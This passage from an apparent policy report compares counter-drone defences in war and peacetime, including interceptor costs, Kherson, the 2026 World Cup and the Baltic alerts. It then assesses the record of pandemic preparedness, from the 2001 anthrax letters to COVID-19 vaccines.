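The cost exchange compares what a defender spends to stop a weapon with what the attacker paid for it. Price estimates for a Shahed-type drone range from $20,000 (Broad Horizon) to $100,000 (UNITED24 Media). If an interceptor drone costs $3,000 and works 60 per cent of the time, stopping one drone costs $5,000 on average ($3,000 ÷ 0.6). The table generously assumes that a Patriot never misses.

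| Weapon | Cost per drone stopped | Against a $20,000 drone | Against a $100,000 drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor drone | $5,000 | One quarter of the attacker's cost | One twentieth |
| Patriot missile | $4 million | 200 times the attacker's cost | 40 times |

In the example of 600 drones with two attempts at each, the 840 interceptors cost about $2.5 million and stop 504 drones. Stopping the same number with Patriots would cost about $2 billion. The raid costs the attacker $12 million to $60 million. None of these sums includes radars, crews or aircraft, which can cost more than the ammunition. FPRI (2026), an American research institute, estimated that the coalition's costs early in the Iran war were roughly $20 billion, including munitions and lost radars and aircraft.

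The price of an attacking drone is a poor guide to whether it is worth shooting down, though, because a $20,000 drone can destroy a transformer worth much more, or kill a family. Israel's defence ministry estimated that its air defences prevented over $15 billion of property damage in June 2025. Lair estimated that the American and Israeli interceptors used in that war cost between $2.7 billion and $4.7 billion. On these figures, the damage prevented was worth at least three times the cost of the interceptors, before counting any lives saved. The ministry developed many of the systems, so its estimate may be generous, but the shots would have been worth firing even if it were far too high.

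The missiles used to shoot down drones are expensive, but the bigger problem is that they run out. JINSA, an American group that favours close defence ties with Israel, estimated that Bahrain had used up to 87 per cent of its Patriot missiles, and the UAE and Kuwait roughly three-quarters of theirs. The United States had bought only about 650 interceptors since 2010 for THAAD, its system against ballistic missiles, and reportedly used over 150 of them in twelve days in 2025. Factories can't replace such stocks in a few weeks, however much governments spend.

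A country that uses up its best interceptors on drones will have none left for threats that nothing else can stop, such as ballistic missiles. Ukraine intercepted only 8 per cent of Russia's ballistic missiles from September to November (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months*, 2026). Cheap interceptors are valuable largely because they save the expensive ones for these threats.

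### Drones that follow people

Kherson, in southern Ukraine, lies across a river from Russian positions, within range of small camera drones that pilots can steer at a bus, an ambulance or a person walking. *What Can We Do About Drone Attacks on Civilians?* (Greenwood, 2026) finds that deliberate attacks of this kind have become far more common around the world since early 2024. Its examples from August 2026 include a fibre-optic drone attack on a man selling vegetables in a Kherson market.

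The governor of Ukraine's Kherson Oblast said in October that drones struck the region up to 6,500 times a week and that 140,000 people had stayed (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia used everything but nuclear weapons against civilians in Ukraine's Kherson Oblast*). In the worst week, that is one strike for every 22 residents. Most strikes evidently do not hit a civilian, or the toll would be far higher. The UN mission counted 562 civilians killed or injured by short-range drones across Ukraine in September (EconoTimes, *UN Says Ukraine Civilian Casualties Rose 85% in September*). In October it counted 68 killed and 380 injured by these drones, 19 per cent of all civilian casualties.

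A truce has the clearest record of reducing casualties. Six civilians were killed and 105 injured in the Kherson region in October, fewer than in previous months. The UN mission thinks a temporary truce around Oleshky, a town across the river, may be part of the reason. The mission recorded no casualties from attacks in the region during the truce, though mines still hurt people. The toll rose again after the truce ended, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russian attacks kill 9, injure 19 across Ukraine over past day* (2026).

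Local authorities have also hung nets over roads. A drone that flies into a net may tangle its propellers, or explode several metres above a car instead of against it. Nets are cheap and work equally well against drones that are flown by a pilot, connected by cable or able to guide themselves. But they protect only the roads they cover, and crews have to keep repairing them under attack.

Small portable detectors pick up a drone's radio signal nearby, which may give someone time to get indoors or under trees. They can't detect fibre-optic drones, which send no radio signal, so a silent detector no longer means that the sky is clear. Greenwood recalls several cases since 2022 in which a sudden technical change made sound advice about avoiding drones dangerous. Greenwood concludes that aid organisations should still give advice, but should have specialists who revise it far more often than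 once a year.

Closing the most exposed routes puts fewer people within a pilot's view, but it also cuts them off from shops and clinics. Ambulances and repair crews still have to use the dangerous roads. Evacuation beyond the drones' range removes the danger completely for those who leave, but it does not protect the 140,000 who stayed. All four measures probably save lives, but the number is unknown because the UN sorts its monthly casualty figures by weapon and region, not by whether the victim was on a netted road or had a detector.

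Fixed shelters protect people less well from small drones than from missiles. A small drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers three kilometres in under two minutes, and the threat never stops for long enough to sound an all-clear. People also have to come out for water, food and work. If everyone in a district stayed under cover for 22 hours a day, only one in twelve missiles landing at random times would arrive while people were outdoors, but drone pilots can wait and attack during the two hours when people are outside. Protection therefore has to cover the journeys between shelters, or make them unnecessary by bringing supplies to people's homes.

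Gathering people in one place near the front carries its own danger. On 2 November several bombs, not drones, hit a school and its underground shelter in Komyshuvakha, in south-eastern Ukraine, where civilians had come to collect aid. Ukrainian authorities reported 72 dead and four missing, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *In Ukraine Civilians Die at Alarming Rates Amid Intensifying Attacks* (2026).

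### What could a city at peace copy?

The equipment transfers fairly easily, since any city could buy radars, microphones, software and cheap interceptors. The Gulf states have also shown that a country can defend itself well without years of war. The UAE stopped 94 per cent of the drones in the first week or so of the first sustained campaign against it. But it had spent decades buying layered defences against a known enemy, and it still needed help. In March 2026, Ukraine sent 201 military advisers to the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, and the United States approved an $8.46 billion emergency defence package for the UAE, according to Fainberg and Fadlon.

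Trained, experienced crews are harder to get than equipment. Ukraine has a mobilised army with specialised units that shoot at drones almost every night, whereas a peacetime crew may not see a hostile drone until a real attack. CSIS recommends dedicated units and constant exercises that simulate large attacks, which cost money every year even if no attack comes.

Ukraine has closed its airspace to civilian flights, so an unknown track there is probably hostile. Over a city at peace, it is much more likely to be a police helicopter, a delivery drone or an airliner. Even experienced forces can misidentify aircraft, as the loss of three F-15Es over Kuwait shows. Jamming can disrupt phones and aircraft navigation, and bullets and wreckage fall on the people below. Peacetime law also restricts who may jam or shoot.

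The largest difference between a wartime raid and a terrorist attack may be distance. Drones on their way to Kyiv usually cross a defended border and open country, where crews can fire at them safely. A terrorist group could launch from inside the city, so the warning would be short, closer to Kherson's than to Kyiv's. The group would have far fewer drones than Russia, but a small defence is easily overwhelmed. If a city's crews can make 20 interception attempts, each with a 60 per cent chance of success, they will stop 12 drones on average. That would leave 8 from a raid of 20 and 38 from a raid of 50.

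Interceptors bought now may also be out of date by the time a city needs them. Ukraine's interceptor drones had the advantage in May, but by July Russia was launching 1,500 jet-powered drones a month, and many of the interceptors could not catch them. Against an enemy that keeps changing its drones, small regular orders from a factory that can expand quickly would protect a city better than one large purchase. The city would still need enough interceptors in stock for the first night of an attack, because the factory could not supply more in time.

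## What have peacetime counter-drone programmes built?

Outside war zones, governments have mostly built drone defences for particular places and dates, such as a stadium on match day. The largest effort so far, at the 2026 World Cup in the United States, removed hundreds of drones but faced no known attack. Careless hobbyists flew most of those drones. Lithuania and Latvia have a more serious problem, because drones entered their airspace in 2026 and both countries sent real air-raid alerts to the public.

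### The United States and the World Cup

Until late 2025, only a few federal agencies could legally bring down a drone in the United States. CSIS's *Playbook or Rental?* (2026) reports that stadiums and other venues had asked these agencies for help 121,000 times since 2018 and received it 77 times. In December 2025, Congress passed the SAFER SKIES Act, which lets state and local police take down drones once they have trained for it.

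Congress set aside $500 million for state and local counter-drone work (U.S. Department of Transportation, *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Celebrates Successful Counter-Drone Efforts*, 2026). The first half went to the World Cup host states and the Washington area. The rest is due to reach all states and territories in the 2027 fiscal year (FEMA, *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems Grant Program Frequently Asked Questions*). California received $34.6 million, the trade news site Unmanned Airspace reported, and Missouri $14.2 million. Police in Kansas City, Missouri, bought detection sensors and "drone guns" that jam a drone's signals (Small Wars Journal, *Counter-UAS Operations at the World Cup*, 2026).

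At the 2026 World Cup, American stadiums used radar, radio sensors and cameras to detect drones. The preferred response was to use electronic devices that can read a drone's control link and land it in a chosen spot. Another system could catch a drone in a tethered net and tow it away intact. Andrew Giuliani, who ran the White House task force for the tournament, said that all 78 American matches had this protection, as did one fan festival in each host city (ABC News' *All 78 World Cup matches have counter-drone technology* (2026)). Team hotels and training grounds had flight bans, but he did not promise them counter-drone protection.

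During the 39-day World Cup, authorities detected almost 1,600 drones, or about four a day in each of the 11 host cities, and seized more than 700, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Road to Victory* (2026). The FBI seized 59 in Los Angeles (ABC7 Los Angeles, *59 drones were seized by authorities in LA during World Cup*, 2026). Few of the pilots seem to have meant harm, since high-risk activity was only a small share of the total, according to The Drone Girl's *700+ drones seized at World Cup* (2026).

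The number of seizures is a poor guide to how many armed drones the teams would have stopped. Partway through the tournament, officials had counted more than 500 seizures but only about 300 drones that teams had "mitigated" without force, according to DroneDJ's *1,100 drones challenge FIFA World Cup security, 500 already seized*. Officers probably took many of the others from pilots on the ground. That works with a hobbyist in a car park, but it may come too late if an armed drone is already on its way. The totals also don't show how many of the roughly 900 unseized drones flew over a crowd.

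The most serious threat made public that summer was an alleged plot to fly drones carrying explosives over a martial-arts event at the White House on 14 June. The FBI said it had learned of the plot on 10 June, and federal prosecutors charged five men. If the allegations are true, ordinary police work stopped the attack before any counter-drone crew had to.

Military bases need permanent cover. The head of US Northern Command has said that unauthorised drones appear at military installations once or twice a day, according to the chief executive of Base Operations, which sells software for analysing the sightings. She also said that some officers on recent deployments still logged drones in a spreadsheet and turned it into a slide every day (Vincent, *AFWERX moves to operationalize counter-drone analytics prototype as unauthorized incursions surge*, 2026). In August 2025 the Pentagon set up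 Joint Interagency Task Force 401 to test equipment, streamline safety standards and bring the agencies together. A year later its commander said it still had "a ton of work to do" (Vincent, *One year in, America's counter-drone task force*, 2026).

### Why peacetime defenders rarely shoot

American law protects drones as aircraft, so shooting one down can be a federal crime. Listening to its signals may break wiretapping law, and taking control of it may break computer-fraud law. Certified local agencies are now exempt from these laws under strict conditions, according to HSToday's *New Federal Counter-Drone Rule Gives Local Police and Corrections Agencies Authority*. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) lists the conditions. Officers who will disable drones need a two-week course at an FBI school in Alabama.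 Their agency must use approved equipment, sign a plan for each operation and notify the federal authorities in advance. It must also tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) within five minutes after switching on a system to disable drones. Local police also need permission from the FCC (2026), the communications regulator, before using equipment that transmits radio waves.

Most of this paperwork is done before a drone appears, so it need not slow a crew down. But police can legally act only in places that already have a plan. A power station or prison can have a standing plan that lasts up to a year, but a street market will probably have none. By 1 July 2026 the FBI school had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies, in a country with roughly 18,000 police forces.

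Even with permission to shoot, defenders have reasons not to. The FBI ruled out shooting drones down at the World Cup because the wreckage would fall on a city (ABC News' *At World Cup stadiums, there will be zero tolerance for drones* (2026)). Jammed drones can fall too. Jamming can also disrupt phones, emergency radios, and the radar and satellite navigation of passing airliners. CTIA, the American wireless industry's trade body, is contesting the regulator's interpretation of the law on jamming, according to DWT's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026). In November 2026 five federal departments agreed that the FAA would review proposed systems for safety and could restrict the airspace if it was not satisfied, as Vincent reported in *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026). An FBI official told Vincent that even a harmless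 drone could cause a stampede at a large event. An alarm that made a whole stadium rush to leave could also cause one.

Crews must also tell an attacker from a hobbyist. The US Air Force's transport command wants to know whether each drone's pilot is "careless, clueless, or criminal". The NFL, the American football league, recorded 2,845 drone incidents in 2023, so an attacker's drone would be one among thousands of harmless ones. In a no-fly zone, every unauthorised drone is breaking the rules, but crews still don't know the pilot's intentions. At the World Cup the FBI treated every drone as a possible attack, which was practical largely because landing a hobbyist's drone electronically does little harm.

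According to CSIS, World Cup officials expected to have about 90 seconds to decide what to do after detecting a drone. A small drone flying at 15 metres a second, a fairly ordinary speed, covers 1,350 metres in that time. The no-fly zone around each stadium extended 3.5 miles (5.6 kilometres), which the same drone would take about six minutes to cross. But officials get the extra minutes only if the sensors reach the edge of the zone and the pilot launches from outside it. *Protection of Critical Infrastructure* (Morrow and Pitsky, 2021) notes that some organisations require a guard to see the drone before anyone responds, which is often too late.

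Jamming a drone or taking over its control link does little if the drone steers itself. The only system publicly chosen for the World Cup that could physically stop a drone was a net, which catches drones one at a time and so would be slow against a swarm.

### Europe's plans and Britain's gaps

Each European Union (EU) member state is responsible for protecting its own airports and power plants. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* (February 2026) reports that drones have disrupted airports, come close to hitting airliners and interfered with power plants and district heating. It proposes registration for all drones above 100 grams, a testing centre for counter-drone equipment, and stress tests of how well critical infrastructure copes with intrusions. It also includes a voluntary joint purchasing scheme (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission adopted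 action plan on drone and counter drone security*, 2026) and emergency response teams (European Commission summary, 2026).

Most of these were proposals when the Commission published them, and much depends on national governments taking part. Registration would help the police rule out law-abiding pilots. The EU had more than two million registered pilots at the end of 2024. Attackers are unlikely to register, but their drones would be easier to notice with fewer unidentified drones in the air.

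Companies that run airports or power stations usually have no legal power to stop a drone, but they can take passive measures. Morrow and Pitsky recommend recording normal drone traffic for several months so that unusual flights stand out. When one appears, the site can sound a siren, move people indoors, shield sensitive equipment and send guards to find the pilot, whom some detection systems can locate. Sites can practise these responses like a fire drill.

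The fallback is to suspend operations, which is expensive. When drones appeared near Danish airports in 2025, the authorities stopped flights rather than shoot, because of the danger to civilians and aircraft. Palmer (2025), in *Considerations for hybrid drone defence*, calls this humane but unsustainable, since anyone could then close an airport at any time with a few cheap drones.

Britain has had a counter-drone strategy since 2019, but Palmer found little detail on how national and regional bodies would work together. Many important British sites rely on geofencing, software that keeps some manufacturers' drones out of restricted areas but does not stop modified drones. The Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006 limits what airports and ports may use, so the police and armed forces are mostly responsible for stronger measures. The Royal Air Force has a counter-drone wing of two regular squadrons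 and one reserve squadron, which has supported planned public events. Palmer doubts that the wing could protect several sites at short notice while also doing its military work, and proposes adding regional police teams. Palmer's assessment dates from November 2025 and may miss more recent changes.

### The Baltic alerts

Lithuania declared its first air-raid alert in May 2026, after drones entered its airspace. Two months later, *Do you know where your nearest shelter is?* (Gaučaitė-Znutienė, 2026) reported that only one in five Lithuanians knew where their nearest shelter was.

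Early on 27 November, Latvian forces detected a drone moving close to the border, and it briefly entered Latvia, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Nacionālie bruņotie spēki informē par gaisa telpas apdraudējumu Ludzas un Balvu novados*. At 2.30 a.m. the forces issued an orange alert for Ludza, a municipality near the Russian border. NATO fighters responded, and the Latvians launched an interceptor drone, which returned to its launch site. The alert ended at 2.55. Balvi, the municipality to the north, was then under a less urgent yellow warning until about 3.30.

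The army did not report shooting the drone down or say who had launched it. Russia's Leningrad region was fighting off a drone attack at the time, according to *Łotwa* (2026) in the Polish newspaper Nasz Dziennik, so the drone may have strayed from it. Reuters' *Drone briefly violates Latvian airspace, Latvian armed forces say* (2026) described the incursion as the latest of several into EU and NATO territory, and the Latvian forces expect more while the war in Ukraine lasts.

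Latvia's warning system seems to have worked well. The alerts covered particular municipalities and ended once the threat had passed. Moving the warning north made sense because a propeller drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour could have covered 75 kilometres during the 25-minute alert. The Ludza warning told people to follow the same two-wall rule as in Ukraine (Teige 2026, *Drone Intrusion Triggers Latvian Air Alerts*), which was sensible advice for a town without a fully equipped shelter.

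There is much less evidence on how people responded. Teige's *Latvian Air Alerts Expose Unfinished Shelters* (2026) cites one resident who told the broadcaster TV3 of sleepless nights and uncertainty, but neither Teige nor the army says how many people woke up or moved to a safer room. In Ukraine, phone data showed that people responded less over six months of alerts. Latvia will face the same risk if one stray drone can wake a whole municipality every few weeks. Its forces can't simply ignore such drones, because they may not know in time whether one is armed.

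The night tested detection, warning and the decision to launch, but not interception. It also showed the strain a single drone can cause, since this one drew in fighters and an interceptor and triggered alerts in two municipalities.

### What would it take to cover a whole city?

The World Cup figures allow a rough estimate of how many sites would cover a hypothetical city of 800 square kilometres, about the land area of New York City. The number depends mainly on how far from its equipment a crew can stop a drone. The generous case assumes 5.6 kilometres, the radius of a stadium's no-fly zone. The cautious case assumes 2 kilometres, slightly more than a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers in the 90-second decision time. The circles around the sites must overlap to leave no gaps, so each site adds coverage of about 2.6 times the square of its radius.

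For equipment, we assume Missouri's $14.2 million paid for two sites, a stadium and a fan festival, or $7.1 million each. For staff, we assume each site has four people on duty around the clock, each post takes five employees to fill, and each employee costs $150,000 a year.

| | Reach of 5.6 km | Reach of 2 km |
|---|---|---|
| Area that each site adds | 82 km² | 10.4 km² |
| Sites needed | 10 | 77 |
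| Equipment | $71 million | $547 million |
| Staff | 200 | 1,540 |
| Staff cost per year | $30 million | $231 million |

In the cautious case, equipment for this one city would cost more than the $500 million Congress provided for the whole country. If one person on duty at each site had to be certified to disable drones, the city would need 50 certified officers in the generous case and 385 in the cautious one. By July, the FBI school had trained 61 officers for the entire United States.

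The true cost could be lower, because neighbouring sites could share radars and a control room, or higher, because tall buildings block sensors and equipment goes out of date. Current federal grants don't cover upkeep after September 2028.

False alarms would be harder to manage in a city than at a stadium, because a city can't ban all drones year-round. If a city had 1,000 lawful flights a day and its system wrongly flagged one in 200, crews would have to investigate five lawful flights a day, perhaps for years without seeing an attacker.

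Even this network could fail against a concentrated attack. If each site could stop two drones at once, the 77 sites could stop 154 in total. But if 20 drones flew at one district, perhaps three sites would be close enough to help. They would stop six, and 14 would get through.

Detection and warning would be much easier to extend to a whole city than the power to stop drones. American officers can qualify for detection work online for free, and sensors that only listen or watch do not interfere with phones or aircraft. A city could put crews and nets at its most crowded or dangerous sites and use cheap sensors elsewhere to send local alerts like Ludza's. Residents would still need to know which room to go to.

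## How well has pandemic preparedness worked?

Pandemic preparedness has a mixed record. American doctors and officials limited the harm from the anthrax letters of 2001, but the two large programmes that followed, a smallpox vaccination campaign and a network of air sensors, have shown little benefit. In the COVID-19 pandemic, some of the countries that had looked best prepared did badly. Later studies suggest that preparedness was associated with fewer deaths, though wealth and good government may explain much of the link. Vaccines saved millions of lives, and a few countries kept deaths very low by closing their borders early.

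### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted envelopes of anthrax spores near Trenton, New Jersey, to news organisations and two US senators. Anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, so the attack tested detection and treatment but not outbreak control. *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001* (Jernigan, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2002) reports 22 cases. All 11 people with the skin form survived, but five of the 11 who had inhaled the spores died.

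Doctors were slow to recognise the anthrax infections. The first nine patients all had symptoms by 1 October, but nobody identified the disease until 3 October, when a laboratory grew the bacteria from the spinal fluid of a Florida photo editor. The earliest patient, a newspaper employee in New York, waited 27 days for a diagnosis.

The attacker posted the second batch of letters on 9 October. Six days later, staff in a senator's office opened one and noticed the powder. Officials tested 625 people who might have breathed it in, found spores in the noses of 28, and quickly gave antibiotics to those at risk. None of the Senate staff fell ill.

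Postal workers who had handled the same letter got no such protection at first, because investigators did not expect a sealed envelope to be dangerous. High-speed sorting machines had probably blown spores into the air. Four postal workers in the Washington area developed symptoms the day after the letter was opened, and two died.

About 32,000 people eventually started antibiotics. Officials advised about 10,300 of them to continue for 60 days, since spores can lie dormant in the body for weeks. Nobody at the suspected sites developed anthrax once people there had started the drugs. Jernigan and colleagues concluded that the antibiotics almost certainly prevented disease among Senate staff and probably among postal workers. They could not count the cases prevented, partly because so many people took the drugs.

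Many people did not finish their course of antibiotics. Shepard, Soriano-Gabarro and colleagues interviewed 6,178 people whom officials had advised to take the full 60 days, and only 44 per cent said they had (*Antimicrobial Postexposure Prophylaxis for Anthrax*, 2002). The share was 64 per cent at the Washington sorting centre where the two men who died had worked, and 21 per cent at a New York one. Among those who stopped early, 43 per cent gave side effects as the main reason and 25 per cent thought their risk was low. As with air-raid alerts in Ukraine, people seem to have complied for longer where the danger felt real.

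### The smallpox campaign

The letters made American leaders fear that a hostile state or group might hold the smallpox virus, which vaccination had eradicated from nature by 1980. In December 2002 President Bush announced a plan to vaccinate health workers before any attack, so that they could safely treat patients and vaccinate everyone else.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) aimed to vaccinate about 500,000 volunteers against smallpox in 30 days, then up to 10 million more health and emergency workers. Only one state began on the first day, 24 January 2003. After ten weeks the campaign had reached about 6 per cent of its first target, according to GAO. The Institute of Medicine's *Lessons Learned from the Smallpox Vaccination Program* reports that the campaign had vaccinated fewer than 40,000 people by the end of 2004.

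The problem was not a shortage of vaccine. The armed forces, which could order their members to be vaccinated, had given the vaccine to more than 500,000 people by October 2003, according to *Smallpox Vaccination*, a review of the military programme.

The Institute of Medicine blamed the government's failure to explain its reasons. The vaccine had known and sometimes serious risks, while the president said he had no information that an attack was imminent. The government's vaccine advisers had first recommended vaccinating up to 20,000 people, then raised this to 500,000 by a rough calculation of 100 people in each of some 5,100 hospitals. Nobody gave health workers a public health reason for expanding to 10 million. The CDC seemed unable to speak freely, which strained its relations with the local officials who had to run the campaign.

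Declining the vaccine may have been sensible. One university health system decided to vaccinate only if a case appeared anywhere in the world, the government gave a specific warning, or someone found unauthorised stocks of the virus. This plan was reasonable because the vaccine still protects people who receive it within about three days of exposure, but it relied on hospitals being able to vaccinate very quickly in an emergency.

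The campaign also took staff from other work. In a March 2003 survey, 79 per cent of local health agencies said the campaign had harmed their other preparations for bioterrorism. Some delayed childhood immunisations, and one was short of staff for a tuberculosis outbreak.

### BioWatch

The US government launched BioWatch in 2003 to detect an airborne attack before anyone fell ill. Fixed samplers in places such as airports draw air through filters. Workers collect the filters by hand and take them to a laboratory, which tests them for the genetic signatures of a short list of agents. The journal article *Biosurveillance: A Review and Update* reports that the network covers 31 cities.

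The process can take up to 36 hours, which could still be fast enough for anthrax. The postal workers who inhaled spores in 2001 fell ill four to six days later, so detection after 36 hours would have left at least two and a half days to hand out antibiotics.

The greater doubt is whether BioWatch would detect an attack at all. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs BioWatch, said the system could detect attacks large enough to cause 10,000 casualties. GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015) found no reliable evidence for this. Nobody can release live anthrax in a city as a test, so DHS relied on tests in sealed chambers and on harmless substitutes. It never combined the results with its computer models of an attack.

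Samplers in fixed places would probably miss a contaminated letter opened in an office. They would also miss a new pathogen that they did not test for, and an outbreak that began with a few infected travellers.

DHS cancelled a faster version of BioWatch in 2014 and another upgrade in 2018, then delayed a replacement system. The original network is still running. In April 2026 DHS offered $10 million to local agencies in 17 areas to help operate it (*Homeland Security BioWatch Program*, 2026).

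### Did the best-prepared countries lose fewer people to COVID-19?

The Global Health Security Index came out in October 2019, weeks before the first known COVID-19 cases. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, their health systems, their compliance with international norms, and their "risk environment", which includes government effectiveness and public trust in government. The United States came first and the United Kingdom second. Singapore was 24th and China 51st, as *Health system resilience and pandemic response* notes.

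Preparedness scores did badly in their first tests. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared countries' scores with their COVID-19 deaths per million up to July 2020. The correlation was 0.31 on a scale from −1 to 1, so countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths, though the relationship was weak. Most other early studies also found that the Global Health Security Index had failed, according to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*.

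These comparisons had two serious faults. First, well-prepared countries are better at counting deaths. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues estimated in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) that high-income countries recorded about 75 per cent of their COVID-19 deaths up to the end of 2021, while sub-Saharan Africa recorded about 9 per cent. Second, well-prepared countries tend to have older populations, and COVID-19 mostly killed old people.

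Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index*, tried to correct for differences in testing and age structure across 183 countries. They used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier years, because these don't depend on testing. They then divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at the American rate. The correlation between index scores and excess deaths was 0.11 before the age adjustment and −0.39 after it, so better-prepared countries tended to have fewer deaths for their age structure.

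The link is moderate, accounting for about 15 per cent of the variation between countries. It disappeared when the researchers used estimates of excess deaths from the World Health Organization (WHO) or The Economist, which rely more on reported deaths. Some of the researchers worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps produce the Index.

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) also allowed for age and undercounting, but found no meaningful link between preparedness and either the infection rate or the death rate among those infected. It covered 177 countries and adjusted for income and several other conditions.

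Islands may have obscured the link between preparedness scores and excess deaths. *The Global Health Security Index*, by Boyd, Baker and Wilson, describes an analysis that separated 47 islands from 142 other jurisdictions and adjusted for income and corruption. Among the non-islands, a jurisdiction with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people could expect about 27 fewer if its score were 10 points higher. Among the islands, the score made no difference to excess deaths.

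The newest test, *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026), used 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Countries with higher Index scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But among advanced economies alone, and among emerging economies alone, the link was not statistically significant in most years. These groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Still, much of what the Index measures seems to be whether a country is rich and well governed.

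The individual parts of the Index support this. In the 2023 analysis by Ledesma and colleagues, the correlation with deaths was −0.60 for government effectiveness but only −0.14 for laboratory systems and −0.03 for emergency response operations. A crude score is a poor measure of how good laboratories are or whether leaders act on their results, so the weak correlation doesn't show that laboratories are useless. But a government can't assume that raising its score by 10 points would save as many lives as the comparison between countries implies.

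### The missing masks

The United States, at the top of the ranking, entered the pandemic with too few masks. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the federal government released about 85 million N95 masks, which filter out fine particles, from the Strategic National Stockpile, its reserve of medicines and equipment. It never replaced most of them. In March 2020 officials estimated that the stockpile held about 1 per cent of the 3.5 billion masks that health workers would need in a severe year-long pandemic.

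The response to the anthrax letters was partly to blame. The New York Times reported in 2021 that the government had spent nearly half of the stockpile's annual budget on anthrax vaccine for most of the previous decade. Officials had prepared for a repeat of the last attack at the expense of a cheap product useful against almost any airborne disease.

Respirators also expire, as their straps and filters deteriorate. Canada threw away about two million expired ones in 2019. A government can avoid this waste by passing older stock to hospitals, which use respirators every day, and replacing it with new ones. Few governments had done so, and the rest could not restock in 2020 because every country was trying to buy masks at once. China, which made about half of the world's supply, needed them for its own people.

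### Closing the border early

Islands had an average of 59 excess deaths per 100,000 people in 2020 and 2021, compared with 193 elsewhere, according to Boyd and colleagues, who attribute much of the gap to border control. In *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes*, Boyd, Baker and colleagues (2025) compared 193 countries and found lower excess mortality in those that had aimed to keep the virus out or eliminate it, after adjusting for income, corruption and island status.

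New Zealand, the best-known case, closed its border to most foreigners on 19 March 2020 and began a strict lockdown six days later. By the end of the year it had recorded 25 COVID-19 deaths in a population of five million.

Closing borders delays infections, so its value depends on what a country does with the time gained. New Zealand had vaccinated most adults before the virus spread widely in 2022. Hong Kong had also kept the virus out, with just over 200 deaths in the first two years. But many of its oldest residents were still unvaccinated when the Omicron variant arrived, and more than 9,000 people died in the next few months.

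The economic cost of trying to eliminate COVID-19 may have been lower than critics feared. König and Winkler (2021), in *The impact of government responses to the COVID-19 pandemic on GDP growth*, studied 44 countries and found that tightening restrictions did less damage to growth in countries pursuing elimination than in others. The result depended on which countries they counted as pursuing elimination.

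All of this evidence is observational, and countries with easily controlled borders were more likely to try elimination. Elimination would also be much harder if an attacker released a pathogen in several countries at once, because some of them would have the disease before anyone noticed it.

### Masks in Bangladesh

*Impact of community masking on COVID-19* (Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues, 2022) describes the largest randomised trial of masks during the pandemic, which covered 600 villages and about 342,000 adults in Bangladesh. In half of the villages, the researchers' teams handed out free masks, asked local leaders to wear them and reminded people in public. Mask-wearing rose from 13 to 42 per cent. The researchers then tested blood from people who reported symptoms to see who had been infected.

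In villages without the mask programme, 0.76 per cent of adults had symptoms and a positive blood test, compared with 0.68 per cent in villages with it. After adjustments, the reduction was about 9 per cent, with a plausible range from nothing to 18 per cent. Surgical masks seemed to work better than cloth ones, particularly among people over 60, whose infections fell by about 35 per cent in villages that received surgical masks.

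Chikina, Pegden and Recht (2022) disputed the result in *Re-analysis on the statistical sampling biases of a mask promotion trial in Bangladesh*. The two groups had almost the same number of confirmed cases, 1,086 with the programme and 1,106 without. The rates differed mainly because the first group had about 178,000 people and the second about 164,000. Staff knew which villages were getting masks and may have tried harder to enrol people there. If the two groups of villages were really about equal in size, most of the benefit would disappear.

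The mask trial is weak evidence of a small benefit. It tested a campaign that left more than half of people unmasked, so it can't show how well masks protect people who wear them consistently. It also measured infections rather than deaths.

### How many lives did vaccines save?

The evidence for vaccines is much stronger. In the trial of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, which had about 43,000 participants, 8 people who received the vaccine developed COVID-19, compared with 162 who received a placebo. Regulators authorised it in December 2020, less than a year after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The 100 Days Mission, an international effort, aims to cut that time to about three months.

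Estimates of how many lives COVID-19 vaccines saved differ by a factor of eight. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley et al., 2022) estimated 19.8 million in the first year alone. *Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved by COVID-19 Vaccination During 2020–2024* (Ioannidis, Pezzullo et al., 2025) estimated 2.5 million over nearly four years, with a range of 1.4 to 4 million.

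Both figures come from models of what would have happened without vaccines, and small differences in the assumptions can multiply into large differences in the estimate. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 million vaccinated old people would have caught the virus. If it kills 3 per cent of unvaccinated people their age and the vaccine prevents 90 per cent of those deaths, vaccination saves 270,000 lives. If the virus kills 1.5 per cent and the vaccine prevents 75 per cent, vaccination saves 112,500.

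Ioannidis and colleagues assumed that the virus was less deadly and the vaccines less protective than Watson and colleagues did. They also left out the people whom vaccination protected indirectly, by slowing the spread and relieving hospitals, which makes their figure too low. Watson and colleagues included that benefit, but it made up only about a fifth of their total, so it explains little of the gap. Their model assumed that, without vaccines, people would have mixed as much as they did in 2021. Many would probably have been more careful, which makes their figure too high.

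The true number is probably in between. Even the low estimate is one life saved per 5,400 doses, which is very good value for an injection that cost a few dollars to a few tens of dollars.

### Trust

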